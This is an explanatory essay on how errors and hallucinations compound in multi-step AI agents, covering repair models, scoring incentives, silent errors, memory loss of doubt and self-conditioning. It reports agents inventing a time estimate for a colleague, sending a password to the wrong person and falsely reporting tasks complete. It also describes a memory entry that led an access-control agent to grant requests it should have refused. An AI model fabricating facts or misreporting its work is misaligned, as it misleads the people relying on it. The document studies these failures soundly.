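Some errors are permanent, though. An agent cannot unsend an email, and it may run out of time before it finds its mistake. Wang and colleagues model this with three states. A run is clean if it contains no unrepaired error, contaminated if it contains one that the agent could still repair, and failed if the damage is irreversible. In their example, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. They vary the chance r that the agent repairs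 a contaminated run.

Let c and x be the shares of runs that are clean and contaminated after t steps. The shares after the next step are

c′ = 0.97c + rx

x′ = 0.03c + (0.95 − r)x,

and the remaining runs have failed. All runs start clean. The table follows 10,000 of them, first with no repair and then with r = 0.5, so that the agent repairs half of the contaminated runs at each step.

| Steps | No repair: clean | No repair: contaminated | No repair: failed | r = 0.5: clean | r = 0.5: contaminated | r = 0.5: failed |
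|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,700 | 300 | 0 | 9,700 | 300 | 0 |
| 2 | 9,409 | 576 | 15 | 9,559 | 426 | 15 |
| 3 | 9,127 | 829 | 44 | 9,485 | 478 | 36 |
| 100 | 476 | 624 | 8,900 | 7,342 | 402 | 2,256 |

Without repair, the clean share in the last row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. The contaminated share, found by adding up the runs that became contaminated at each step and have survived since, is 1.5 × (0.97¹⁰⁰ − 0.95¹⁰⁰), or 6.2%. So 11% of runs have survived, and more than half of those contain an error.

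With repair, roughly 77% of runs survive 100 steps. After the first few steps, about 5.2% of surviving runs are contaminated at any time, and 5% of those fail at each step, so about 0.26% of all surviving runs fail per step. A contaminated run that survives may still deliver a wrong result, but nearly all the survivors are clean.

Repair slows the exponential decline but doesn't stop it. In this example, survival drops below one half at 269 steps instead of 44, but only 7% of runs survive 1,000 steps. LeCun's conclusion therefore holds in the long run whenever each step carries some minimum risk of irreversible failure. His critics are right that this risk can be far smaller than the agent's error rate.

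A repair rate of one half is optimistic compared with recent measurements. In the model, the share of contaminated runs that end in repair rather than failure is r/(r + b), where r is the chance of repair at each step and b is the chance of failure. With r = 0.5 and b = 0.05, agents would eventually repair 91% of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (55%) on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, and from 66 of 201 (33%) on web tasks. In *ReflectPO*'s preliminary experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19% of its erroneous steps, as judged by a larger model.

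With the other two rates unchanged, a repair share of 55% gives a survival rate of 34% over 100 steps, and a share of 19% gives 17%. These figures are rough, because the 3% and 5% rates are invented and an unrepaired error may be harmless. Still, they suggest that ordinary recovery helps much less than the 77% example implies.

Recovery times also show a limit of the model, which assumes that an error has the same chance of repair at every step, however long it has been there. In *When to Intervene?*, the median recovery took two steps for each of the models tested, but the longest on OSWorld took 78. If every error had the same chance of repair at each step, high enough to give a median of two steps, a 78-step recovery would almost never occur. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits the same general kind of chain to records of agents' runs, with both success and failure as possible ends,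 and such chains also ignore how long a run has been in its current state.

The more likely explanation is that errors differ, as runs do. An agent can fix some almost at once, for example when a command fails and returns an error message. An average repair rate understates the danger of the errors that persist. For a silent error, the repair rate r can be close to zero, because the agent has no reason to look for it.

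## How hallucinations enter a plan and why they go unnoticed

Many hallucinations are silent errors of this kind. The model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, with the instruction to give the day and month only if it knew them. It answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three answers were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn, but they were in the requested format, so a program that takes a date as input would have accepted any of them.

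Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report the example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that training on text makes such falsehoods likely, and that the falsehoods persist because of how developers score models.

### Why training on text produces falsehoods

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues show that we should expect a pretrained model to state falsehoods even if every document is true. Their proof compares writing a statement with the easier job of judging whether a statement is valid.

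Suppose a test mixes true statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, with an equal number of false ones picked at random. The model's own probabilities can serve as its answers. It judges a statement valid if it would write that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The theorem is then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ.

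Here |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more possible errors than valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often real text contains them. Pretraining tends to keep δ small.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose a model gives some true statements a probability below the threshold because it has not learned them, and these statements make up 10% of real text. If the model is well calibrated, about 10% of its output also comes from below the threshold. Nearly all of that output is false, because false statements below the threshold greatly outnumber true ones, so about 10% of what the model writes is false. In the judging test, the same gap in its knowledge produces an error rate of only 5%, because true statements make up half the test, which accounts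 for the theorem's factor of two.

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern lets them work out which of 365 dates is a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will invent facts like birthdays from the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. This measure of how much a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely invent a country's capital, because the training text repeats capitals many times.

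Models can also hallucinate when they have all the information they need. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, because models read text as tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word in its reasoning and correctly counted one D.

The facts an agent invents are often about its surroundings, such as the address of a company's repository, which may not appear in any training text. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it compares a model's output with the text it learned from. But the agent is in much the same position as a model asked for a birthday that wasn't in its training text. Many answers look plausible, and the agent has no basis for picking the right one until it looks it up.

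### Scoring that rewards a guess

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues think the falsehoods persist because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, including SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can repair real software.

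*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, measured the effect on four leading models using 4,326 factual questions. The researchers had each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but the published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would place GPT-5 lower when it declines in this way, even though that version is more trustworthy.

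Their remedy is to state the scoring in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty, 75% for three points and 90% for nine. With the scoring stated, answering twice improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. When they answered only once, the models still guessed too often. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

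This incentive may reach agents through training as well as leaderboards. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) uses it to explain the researcher Yin's finding, which links training on school mathematics problems to hallucinated tool use. The paper also argues that new scoring rules would fix only part of the problem, and that models need separate training in honesty.

### Is hallucination a matter of incentives?

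OpenAI, which employed most of the researchers behind this theory, says in *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) disagree in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that a transformer, the network design behind these models, must always produce a next token and has no internal way to tell whether its text is true. In their view, rewards change how often a model declines to answer but don't give it the ability to tell when it should. They report that false answers stopped only when an outside program checked each claim against a structured store of facts and blocked those that failed.

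A model has to write something, but it can write "I don't know." The claim that models have no useful sense of their own uncertainty is harder to accept, because Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' internal activity helped predict whether their answers were correct. Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models by asking them to classify microbes with made-up names and allowing them to answer "NA". The models invented a classification 33.6% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for the small model Llama-3.2-3B. Their broadly shared architecture can't explain such a spread. The outside checker is good evidence that checking works where a reliable store of facts exists, but much weaker evidence that nothing else can work.

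Another objection concerns the definition of truth. The theory grew out of a 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework defines a fact as whatever the source of the documents contains. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The later papers avoid this problem by dividing statements into valid ones and errors from the start. They still assume error-free training text, but mistakes in real text would probably raise the error rate.

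### Rates measured in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the announcement briefly showed 2% and 9.4% before returning to the original figures. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of test items. The improvement may well be real, but nobody outside the company can say what the 4.2% rate means for a particular task.

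Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall from which the firm has removed questions that had become too easy, defines its hallucination rate more clearly. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, which also include those it declined or answered in part. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

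Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That makes its hallucination rate about 69%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 knew more answers, but it was far more likely than Gemini 4 Carbon to give a false one when it didn't know, as one would expect if developers compete on accuracy.

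None of these figures is an error rate per step. Most steps in a plan are easier than a hard quiz question, and an agent can often look up what it doesn't know.

### Where false output enters a plan

A false statement can enter at any point in an agent's loop, including the initial plan, which may rely on something that doesn't exist. *MIRAGE-Bench* mentions an agent on SWE-bench that tried to force through a bug fix by including a nonexistent software package. Such an error is often easy to notice because the program stops when it can't find the package, but only if somebody runs that part of the code.

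An agent may call a real tool with an invented argument. One agent told its browser to click on element 339 when the button's identifier was "a339", perhaps because most of the other identifiers on the page were plain numbers. Normally the browser reports that no such element exists, but if the page had contained an element 339, the agent would have clicked on the wrong thing and received no error.

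Fabricated lookups give no such warning. An agent in the simulated company asked a colleague, Sarah, to approve the deletion of several repositories, and she replied with a question that the agent's instructions didn't cover. It answered "1-2 weeks" without looking anything up, and nothing it had read supported that estimate. The chat software delivered the message normally, and Sarah had no way to tell that the agent had made up the figure.

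In another run in the same company, the agent had to tell several people about their invalid passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but its command was malformed and the screen still showed the conversation with Mike. The agent proceeded as though it showed Mark's and sent Mark's password to Mike. This is a misreported observation, and all the software involved worked correctly after the failed click.

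False memories concern what the agent has already done. If the agent booking a business trip has paid for the flight but treats the payment as still due, it may pay again, and the second payment will go through as smoothly as the first.

A false report of completion is perhaps the most damaging hallucination, because it can end the run. On WorkArena, a set of office tasks in business software, agents have assumed that an action succeeded when it had not. If the agent then reports that the task is finished, it takes no further steps in which it might notice the error.

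*MIRAGE-Bench* and the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* would both call the password message a hallucination, but they classify such cases differently. The survey classifies them by the stage where the error arose and traces each error to the agent's "belief state", its internal picture of its surroundings. *MIRAGE-Bench* classifies them by what the action contradicts.

The difference matters when a plan leaves out a necessary step, which the survey lists among the causes of reasoning hallucinations. *MIRAGE-Bench* treats flawed planning as ordinary error unless the agent has fabricated or misperceived something. Its approach is narrower and easier to apply, because a judge can check an action against the record of the run but can't inspect a belief state directly.

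*MIRAGE-Bench* makes its cases repeatable by freezing a run just before a risky moment, such as a page that fails to change or a goal that cannot be reached. It then prompts a model for the next action, and a second model judges whether that action is faithful. This measures how models behave at moments chosen for their risk, but not how often such moments come up in ordinary work.

### The cost of silence

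Suppose an agent makes an error in 5% of its attempts at a step. One error in five is silent, and the rest are loud, meaning that they produce a failure message and the agent tries again. Out of 10,000 attempts, 9,500 are right, 100 are silently wrong and 400 fail loudly. The agent discards the 400 and repeats those steps with the same odds. Of the results it accepts, 9,500 in every 9,600 are right, or 98.96%.

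In general, if ε is the error rate per attempt and h is the share of errors that are silent, then

accuracy per accepted step = (1 − ε) / (1 − ε(1 − h)).

The table applies this to a plan of 50 steps with ε = 5%, where any silent error ruins the result.

| Share of errors that are silent | Accuracy per accepted step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 8% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 27% |
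| 20% | 98.96% | 59% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 77% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The agent's error rate is the same in every row. When one error in five is silent, the 50 steps take about 52 attempts on average, so retries add little work. If every error were silent, the agent would need an error rate of about 1% to reach the same 59%. Making four errors in five detectable therefore helps about as much as preventing them.

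The formula makes two assumptions that aren't safe in practice. It treats retries as independent, so that an agent that has just failed is as likely to succeed on the next attempt as on the first, and it assumes that a failed attempt does no damage. But if a tool doesn't exist, calling it again will fail every time, and an agent under pressure to continue may make something up instead. Suppose that half of the steps that fail loudly end in a silent error like this and the other half end correctly. Accuracy per accepted step drops to 97%, and success over 50 steps falls from 59% to 22%. In the renamed-account run, the agent similarly failed loudly four times and then messaged the wrong person.

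### Checks that a hallucination passes

The simplest automatic check tests whether the output has the right form. Kalai's three false birthdays would all pass this check, as would a well-formed web address that leads to the wrong repository. Such checks catch slips like the missing "a" in the button's identifier only when the result is impossible as well as wrong.

Readers can't reliably judge whether an output is correct by how confident it sounds. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models learn to sound sure, whether or not they are right, when the system that scores their answers during training favours confidence and detail. It adds that models consistently overestimate how likely they are to be right.

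Checking that a cited source exists helps more, but it still misses many hallucinations. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports results from HalluHard, a test built on 950 opening questions in law, research, medicine and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, but the rate at which the source failed to support the claim was still 29.5%, down from 83.9%. A checker that confirmed only that each source existed would have missed most of the remaining hallucinations.

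Asking the same question again would have exposed the hallucinated birthdays, since the three answers differed. It would have been less reliable for the count of Ds in DEEPSEEK, because a model that always answers 2 or 3 will often repeat the same wrong answer.

### Finding the responsible step

Even someone who knows that a result is wrong may struggle to find the step that caused the error. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 693 runs by seven agent systems, averaging 7.6 steps each. In 443 of these runs, the final result was plausible but wrong. For each of the 443, human annotators marked the earliest step whose correction would have fixed the result. The researchers then gave 13 models the full record of each run and asked them to find that step.

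The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step in 41.1% of cases. The table gives the percentage of these steps that three of the models found, by type of error.

| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 25.4 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 9.6 |
| Retrieval | 45.1 | 30.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| Reasoning | 64.4 | 44.9 | 57.6 | 10.3 |
| Human interaction | 50.7 | 43.8 | 39.7 | 7.4 |
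| Tool use | 14.6 | 19.4 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| All types | 41.1 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 8.7 |

Tool-use errors were by far the hardest to locate, and GPT-5 did worse on them than random choice. (The paper's headline figure of 11.6% for tool use is the average of five proprietary models, not the best model's score.) Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the judge has to work out the state of the environment after each action, whereas a reasoning error is visible in the text. The category also includes calls the agent should have made but didn't, which leave no entry in the record.

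GPT-5 found 40.3% of the responsible steps in runs of up to five steps but only 23.9% in runs of eleven or more. Having it read each run one step at a time and stop at the first suspected error raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens.

These results probably understate what models can do now. The judges date from 2025, and the researchers kept only difficult cases by removing every run on which four models agreed about the verdict and the step. The humans also found the work difficult, with initial agreement of 77.9% on the responsible step. *AgentHallu* defines hallucination broadly enough to include an unnecessary tool call, so it is better evidence about silent errors in general than about fabrication alone.

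### When admitting uncertainty helps

An agent that says "I don't know" turns a silent error into a loud one, which lowers h in the formula without changing ε. Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate in effect measures h on quiz questions, since it is the share of failures in which the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

Whether holding back helps depends on whether the agent can look up the missing fact. Suppose a plan needs five facts as hard as the ones in that test. If the agent can't look anything up, Claude Fable 5.1 would get all five right about 15% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon about 7%, because Fable answers more of the questions correctly. If the agent can look up any fact the model doesn't fully supply, and the lookup always works, only wrong answers do harm. Carbon gives fewer of them, so the agent would have all five facts right about 79% of the time with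 Carbon and about 29% with Fable. These figures treat the five questions as independent, but the reversal doesn't depend on that.

Models can also be too cautious. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructions to abstain when evidence was missing stopped two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, from inventing answers in a 50-question test, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. An agent that declined as often would stop needlessly about five times in a 50-step task. Training may strike a better balance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

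How cautious an agent should be also depends on the step. If a wrong step would ruin the task, and interrupting a person is a tenth as bad as ruining it, the agent should ask unless it is more than 90% sure the step is right. It can be less sure before a web search that it can repeat, but should be more sure before sending a password. This rule only helps when the agent has some doubt about the step. The agent that sent Mark's password to Mike didn't ask because it assumed it was writing to Mark.

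## How one error makes later errors more likely

An agent that wrongly assumes it is writing to Mark will build its next steps on that assumption. Each of those steps can be sensible in itself, so one error may ruin a run even if the agent never makes another. Errors can also lower a model's accuracy on steps that don't depend on them. Correcting a false fact repairs the steps that depend on it, but it may not restore the accuracy of a model whose context is full of mistakes.

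### What a false fact loses on its way to an action

Suppose an agent is booking a trip that may be cancelled, so it needs a refundable fare. The airline's page doesn't mention refunds, but the agent writes that the 9:40 flight is "probably refundable, like most fares in this class". The fare is not refundable. The table traces this invented example to the point where a second agent pays for the ticket.

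| Where the claim is | What it has become | What survives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | "The 9:40 flight is probably refundable, like most fares in this class" | The doubt, the reasoning and the airline's page | Nothing yet |
| Summary | "Chosen flight: 9:40, refundable" | The flight and the conclusion | The doubt and the reasoning |
| Long-term memory | "This airline's morning fares are refundable" | The conclusion, now broader | The flight, the date and the page |
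| Message to a second agent | "Please pay for the 9:40. We can get a refund." | An instruction and a reason for it | The history in which the recipient could look for a source |
| Action | A payment | The consequence | The claim itself, which the receipt doesn't mention |

While the original sentence is in the context, the agent can reread the page and notice that it doesn't mention refunds. The second agent can't tell the guess from a fact unless it looks up the fare again.

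*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that this kind of loss can occur in memory software, which extracts facts from conversations and stores them for later. Given a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion, a program called mem0 recorded that Alice had administrator clearance. An agent controlling access then granted requests it should have refused. The same thing can happen without an attacker, when a remark that was once true goes out of date. In multi-step runs, one wrong memory carried through every remaining step in all five models tested. The agents responded to how confident the entry sounded, not to where it came from. When the entry preserved the uncertainty with the words "recorded but never verified", the reported rates were 1% or less.

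The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the same risk for agents that do science, where merging old notes can remove the hedging from a finding unnoticed.

Recording doubt isn't always enough, because a memory that was accurate when saved can still mislead later. A fare that was refundable in March may not be in June. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tested a memory that records the reasons for each verdict, so that the agent can check whether they still hold. In the main setting, this was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and needed 37% fewer checks. The method works only to the extent that the agent records its reasons.

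### The square of the length

Researchers who trained robots and driving programs studied a similar problem long before language models could act as agents. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. A good driver stays on the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back onto it. A program that drifts towards the edge meets situations that weren't in its training, and may drift further.

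Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0, if all is well, and 1, if the step is ruined. In situations that the expert would reach, the learner chooses wrongly with probability ε. Until its first error, the learner has done what the expert would do, so the chance that the first error comes at any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case the learner never gets back on course, and an error at the first step ruins all T steps, an error at the second ruins T − 1, and so on. The expected extra cost is therefore

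extra cost ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

Ross and Bagnell state the limit as εT², which also covers error rates that vary from step to step but average ε.

At a rate of one error in 10,000 steps, the formula's upper limit is an average of about half a ruined step on a 100-step task and about 50 on a 1,000-step task. Making the task ten times as long multiplies this limit by about a hundred, because the learner has more chances to make an error and each error can ruin more steps. The chance of making any error at all grows more slowly and is at most εT, in line with the product rule for chains.

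The remedy is to train the learner on the situations its own errors lead to. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell (2011) describe a way to do this, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner first trains on the expert's recordings and then attempts the task itself. The expert marks the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again with these examples added to its data. In a kart-racing game, more recordings of expert laps didn't help because the laps were so alike. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

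After enough rounds, the limit on the extra cost becomes roughly uεT, where T is the length of the task and ε is the error rate in situations the learner reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert could correct any error within a few steps, u is small and the limit grows only in proportion to T. But if one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, such as buying the wrong non-refundable ticket, u can be as large as T, and the limit again grows with the square of T, because more practice doesn't make the action reversible.

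Razied, defending LeCun, applied the same reasoning to text and proposed fixing the problem with a large collection of mistakes and corrections. It seems to matter whose mistakes they are and how the model learns from them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial errors in small multiplication problems and Sudoku. Even a set designed to cover the plausible mistakes failed to teach the models to correct their own. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, has become the main way to teach self-correction. As in DAgger, the learner practises in situations it has created itself.

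The formula gives a worst case, and straying may not be the main problem in practice. Robots often do better if they carry out several actions before looking at the scene again, possibly because fewer decisions give errors less chance to compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested this explanation by adding training data and by using a version of DAgger in which a person takes over to correct the robot. If compounding were the main reason, the robots should then have needed much shorter bursts of action. The length they needed changed only modestly, even where their success rate improved. In a simulated furniture task, it mattered more whether the human expert's moves had depended on earlier events that the robot's program couldn't see.

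### Defending a false claim

A model can also make an error worse by trying to justify it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and the answer was always yes. The other two, where the answer was always no, asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

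ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave their answer in the first word more than 95% of the time, before doing any working. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on 17%. After a wrong answer, they made false claims to support it. GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 does not divide 9677. Across the three sets of questions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims when shown them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

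The models could therefore often reject the false claims they had made. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, and suggest that the models produced the claims to stay consistent with an answer already in the context. The test may overstate this ability, because the right answer to the checking question was normally no, so a model biased toward answering no would pass. But such a bias can't fully explain the result, because the same models often wrongly answered yes to the original questions about senators and flights.

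Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed the errors about senators and cut the error rate to 10% or less for primes and 30% or less for flights. But an error in the reasoning could itself snowball. ChatGPT once wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then listed a third that didn't exist. When GPT-4 still reached a wrong answer, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

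These models are old, and current ones usually reason before answering a hard question, but a similar effect appears in newer open models. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the claims in long answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). An unsupported claim made the next one more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest.

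After a supported claim, the smallest model's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time and the largest model's 29%. Multiplying each rate by the factor by which an unsupported claim raised it gives roughly 80% and 50%. The increase was proportionally greater for the largest model, but that model was still more accurate than the smallest, so the paper's opening sentence, "Bigger language models are less reliable", is misleading.

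Difficult topics could produce the same pattern, because false claims would cluster there even if none caused another. Chakrabarti therefore looked only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. This only partly rules out difficulty as the cause, since one part of an answer can be harder than another. Chakrabarti got stronger evidence by using a larger model's probabilities to steer the words between an unsupported claim and the next claim. This prevented between 21% and 60% of the second errors, so something in the text after the first error was helping to cause the next.

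Later errors were also harder to detect. Semantic entropy, a common detection method, measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning, with differences taken as a sign of hallucination. In Chakrabarti's data, its signal was 28–34% weaker for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series.

### Separating a bad history from a long one

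The running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues (ICLR 2026) shows the effect of past errors most clearly. At each turn, the model only had to look up the number assigned to one word and add it to the total.

All but the two smallest models got the first turn right. But by turn 15, fewer than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, were still free of errors. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the share would not have dropped below half until turn 69, so the model's accuracy was falling as the runs went on.

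A wrong total makes every later total wrong, even if the model makes no other mistakes. The researchers therefore judged each turn by whether the model added the right amount to its previous total, whether or not that total was correct. Accuracy still declined on this measure, so the models were making new errors as well as carrying old ones forward.

The model's accuracy could have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones at a chosen error rate, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history has no errors, any decline since the first turn comes from length. Any further decline when the history has errors comes from those errors, because the length is the same.

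In a hypothetical example, a model is 98% accurate at the first turn. At turn 100, it is 94% accurate if the history contains no errors and 80% accurate if half the answers in it are wrong. The length of the history then accounts for a loss of 4 percentage points, and the earlier errors account for another 14.

The researchers found both effects. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as they added errors. They call this second decline self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. They suggest this happens because training teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers may be another wrong answer.

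Larger models stayed much more accurate over long tasks. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. But they still became less accurate as the number of errors in the history rose, so size alone didn't eliminate self-conditioning.

By contrast, Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before each answer, had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning trains thinking models to get the answer right, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. The harness also removes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approach each turn more independently. The researchers read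 the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer to their earlier answers.

Removing old turns from the context also helped models that don't think before answering, though this works only when the task doesn't need those turns, as with a running sum, which needs only the latest total. Telling models to recheck their work was less successful. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

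The task is artificial, and the measure of a flawless run gives no credit for correcting a mistake. To look for a similar effect in more realistic work, the researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, because an agent that repeats a failed search may be copying its own mistake or may have no better idea.

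### One error that persists

A later experiment on Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off shows how an error can persist without causing new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) describes having the model process a long list of records and number each answer. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added ten to one number in the model's history, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the false number and did not correct it. By Sinha and colleagues' measure, every later step would count as correct, since the model kept adding one.

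When a reminder of the true number came before each message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps. The reminder came from a program that already had the correct count, and agents in ordinary use rarely have such a program. Serval also found that putting irrelevant text before each step caused numbering errors in all 20 runs. So did a list of the codes the model had already seen, which was meant to help with another part of the task.

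Long chains of dependent steps can succeed even when each step needs an exact result. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tested a model on MD5, a procedure that turns a file into a short digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. It presents the result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. According to Serval, the model in that experiment lost track of the round number, which it had to remember without writing it down, whereas Serval's model wrote its count at every step.

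### Does thinking solve the problem?

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that errors in the context can still lower the accuracy of models that reason before answering. They gave 11 such models difficult problems with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table gives accuracy on 13 problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

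| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% |

The strongest models did only slightly worse when given a wrong solution, and on another set of problems GPT-5 did slightly better with one than without. The weaker models' performance dropped much more. Many still did worse when they were explicitly told in the prompt that the solution was wrong. In a number puzzle called the Game of 24, their new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made from scratch were.

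Qwen3-32B's result seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that thinking protected the Qwen3 family, but the tasks differ. A thinking model could compute the running sum without looking back at its earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues told the models to examine the wrong solution. An agent often has to read its history to know what it has already done, so its situation may be closer to Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

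Most of the wrong solutions came from other models, so the main results aren't strictly about self-conditioning. But when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy declined from round to round.

Thinking can also help a model recover from errors. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation. But ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic test that the paper classifies as pattern matching.

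### When work passes between agents

Errors can decrease when another agent takes over. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B write about ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, in 500 chains of two or three agents. Each agent received the original request and all the earlier answers. They split the answers into separate claims and used reference facts and a language model's judgement to give each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last.

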